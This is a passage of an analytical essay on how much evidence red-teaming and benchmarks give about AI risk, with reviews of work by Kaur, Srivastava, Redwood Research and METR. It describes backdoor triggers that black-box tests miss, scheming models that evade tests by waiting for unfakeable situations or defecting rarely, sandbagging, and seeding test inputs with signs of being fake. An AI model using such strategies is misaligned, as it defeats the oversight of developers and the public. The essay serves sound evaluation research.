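A few hundred prompts are therefore plenty to test for common harms, but a clean result is very weak evidence that rare ones are absent. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, no benchmark can double the odds when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur assumes the 100,000 limit. A company could run more prompts, but it would struggle to make them independent.

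Comparing the dangerous model with a perfectly safe one, instead of one that misbehaves half as often, would only halve the number of prompts needed. Counting borderline answers as harmful can reduce the number more, because it raises the rate to be detected, but the result is then about borderline answers.

Kaur checked eight widely used test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. If a model's harm rate is 1 in 100, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harm below 5%. Seven of the suites had that many, but none had the 2,995 needed at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The suites were worse at comparing models. If a new model's harm rate were 0.5% and its predecessor's 1%, a suite's chance of detecting the improvement would range from 14.9% to 59.3%.

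Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, so the audit is a calculation from the sizes of the suites. Some of the suites aren't designed to provoke harmful answers. XSTest, for example, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on these details, because benchmarks of this size provide little information about harms that occur once in 10,000 prompts.

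A skilled red team can do much better than the table suggests. Kaur's campaign with a likelihood ratio of 9 provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because the expert adapts each prompt to the last answer. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the expert tried.

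### Flaws that black-box tests miss

Srivastava aims to show that black-box testing can't reliably measure the risk from models that behave safely except on certain trigger inputs. The paper's three main lower bounds support this conclusion to very different degrees.

One bound concerns an evaluator who takes m random test inputs. Suppose a share ε of test inputs are triggers, compared with a larger share δ of real ones, and the model does harm on every trigger and nowhere else. The evaluator has to estimate the rate of harm in real use, and the model may be either this one or a safe one that is identical except on triggers. For at least one of the two models, her average error is at least

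(δ/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs but half of real inputs, an evaluator with 1,000 tests has an average error of at least 0.11. As in the snow example, the error is large because the tests rarely include the conditions in which the model fails.

Another bound covers evaluators who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. The proof scatters the triggers at random, so every choice has the same chance ε of hitting one. But inputs in real use then hit triggers at the same rate, so the harm rate in use is also about ε. With the same numbers, the theorem guarantees an average error of only about 0.00002. The result therefore doesn't show that an evaluator who adapts her inputs can miss a large risk.

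Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap against such an evaluator. Each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger when applying a secret function to π gives x. Whoever supplies the real inputs can reverse the function, so every real input is a trigger. The evaluator can neither reverse the function nor compute it forward. If she could compute it forward, she could make a trigger by picking any π and calculating the matching x.

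The result depends mostly on this assumption, as Srivastava acknowledges. The assumption also makes the cryptography unnecessary. If the trigger were a secret password that every real input contained, an evaluator who could only send inputs would still have to guess it, even with unlimited computing power. Matching the model's ability wouldn't help her, just as it wouldn't help her find a backdoor whose key only the attacker has.

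Two of the paper's other results have problems. One extends the analysis to triggers whose effects are only partly visible. For adaptive evaluators, its bound is zero when the effects are fully visible, although Srivastava says that it matches the main theorem in that case. The other is a positive result about evaluators who can examine a model's internals, and it uses a formula that is wrong in general. If triggers make up 10% of inputs, a detector finds them with 90% accuracy and each does harm of 1, the formula gives an average harm per trigger of 0.56 instead of 1. Srivastava also notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't show that ordinary training produces such models.

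### A model that is trying to pass

Training could conceivably produce a model with its own reasons to hide a flaw. A model is scheming if it deliberately tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how far red-teaming could rule out scheming.

In the essay's example, a developer wants to block 95% of scheming models and at most 10% of the others. A clean result would then have to be about 20 times as likely for a model that isn't scheming as for one that is. Redwood Research thinks that red-teaming might provide a likelihood ratio of 2 but is unlikely to reach 10. If the developer initially sees a 20% chance that the model is scheming, a ratio of 2 lowers that chance to 11%, while a ratio of 20 would lower it to about 1%.

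The estimate is low partly because a scheming model could wait for a situation that testers can't easily fake. It might act only after a million tokens of realistic work at an AI company, including research papers and experimental results from after its training. To fake that convincingly, testers would need to know which details the model checks.

Even if a scheming model can't recognise tests, it could also misbehave so rarely that they miss it. Suppose testers can run a million trials and the model will receive a billion real requests. If it tries something catastrophic on one request in 10 million, chosen at random, the tests have only about a 10% chance of catching it, but it will make about 100 attempts in real use. This strategy fails if the model gets only a few real opportunities to do serious damage.

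Searching harder creates a different problem, because powerful automated methods can probably find inputs that make almost any current model behave badly, whether or not it is scheming. In Kaur's terms, the search succeeds more often against both unsafe and acceptable models, so the likelihood ratio may hardly improve. A developer could have a disturbing transcript but no way to tell whether it shows a plan or a confused response to a strange input.

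The estimate of 2 is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the essay allows that careless schemers might be easy to catch. An elaborate escape attempt could be strong evidence that a model is scheming. But a clean result seems to be weak evidence against scheming for any model that can follow these simple strategies consistently, even if it isn't more capable than its testers in every respect.

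### Planted flaws, stronger attackers and safety margins

Developers can measure a red team's detection rate by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Kaur calls for such tests on reference models with a known dangerous capability, and says companies often build these models but almost never report the detection rate.

Supporting a strong claim takes many planted flaws. If a team finds 18 out of 20, its estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence lower bound is only 72%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result could then be as low as 3.5 instead of 10. To show with the same confidence that its detection rate is at least 95%, and so the ratio is at least 20, the team would have to find every one of 59 planted flaws. This is the rule of three again, with missed flaws counted as failures.

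Planted flaws must also be as hard to find as real ones. People can plant only flaws they know how to create, while a stronger model may have others. Redwood Research makes a similar objection to studying models deliberately trained to scheme, since developers would have to be very confident that real schemers behave like the trained ones. Still, a team that misses half of the planted flaws learns that its clean reports are weak evidence that a model has no flaws.

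A stronger automated red team, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, raises the detection rate. It is particularly useful against misuse. When the goal is to find out whether outsiders can extract instructions for a weapon, any input that succeeds reveals a fault, even if the same method would succeed against most other models. The results are harder to interpret when the goal is to learn about the model's motives.

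A developer can also build in a safety margin by giving testers advantages that real attackers won't have, such as a version of the model without its filters. If these advantages raise the team's chance of finding an existing flaw from 40% to 90%, the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 1.7 to 10. But if the team succeeds, the developer still has to find out whether the filters would have stopped the attack.

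These margins work best when the likely attacker is a person whose ability is roughly known. If the model itself might be hiding something, the margin has to cover the capability gap between the testers and the model. Developers have often relied instead on the margin between a model's capabilities and those it would need to cause a catastrophe.

### When safety depends on inability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an argument of this kind in October 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was their best guess, but they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

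The reviewers considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review of Anthropic's written case. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and ran no new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.

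As long as a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its limited capability is good evidence of safety, whether or not it would want to carry one out. Anthropic's case begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm undetected. But Anthropic also says this claim could fail if the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or if capabilities change suddenly with scale.

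The overall risk can depend heavily on this claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned in a way nobody has noticed, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model is capable enough to raise the 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, even though the evidence about alignment and safeguards has not changed.

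To bring the risk back to 0.05% through red-teaming alone, the developer would have to reduce the 10% chance of hidden misalignment to 0.2%. That requires a likelihood ratio of about 55, so the red team would have to miss fewer than 2% of misaligned models. Redwood Research doubts that red-teaming can achieve a ratio of even 10.

Evidence of inability also gets harder to collect as models improve, because a test can show a limit to a model's abilities only if the model fails it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

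The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that by August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research could no longer measure improvement. It also says the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR had more access to Anthropic's private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

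A model may also score low on a test because it is sandbagging, so even clear failures become weaker evidence of inability as models get better at sandbagging. There is no settled replacement for this evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

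### Whom testers must match

Rules for developers have to specify, at least roughly, how capable the testers should be. In the European Union, companies can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the code, companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless less advanced ones can conclusively rule out a risk.

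The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the code requires developers to test a model with methods that match the capabilities of people who might misuse it and the model's expected use. These methods must also minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers.

Developers must usually bring in independent external evaluators too. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and should get adequate access, which can include a model's activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip external evaluation if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts. Neither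 of these provisions requires testers as capable as the model.

When the danger is misuse, it makes sense for a red team to match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. That standard has to rise over time because attackers can use AI models too. A red team that could match a criminal group last year may fall short once the group has a better model to help it. When the danger is the model's own behaviour, the capabilities of criminals are the wrong standard.

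Anthropic's risk report considers danger from the model itself. Its case about misalignment has eight main claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The eight claims don't include one that the testers are as capable as the model.

Company policies also leave room for judgment about what to do when the evidence is weak. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. He also says that a separate compliance framework places no binding limits on the company's internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

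A rule that testers must be as capable as the model would be hard to satisfy. The only tester that matches the world's strongest model in general ability may be another copy of it. Anthropic's report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A copy might find flaws that people would miss, but if the model is scheming, the copy may be scheming too. Redwood Research warns that a scheming model asked to write test inputs could deliberately include signs that they are fake, so developers might have to use a weaker model that they trust more.
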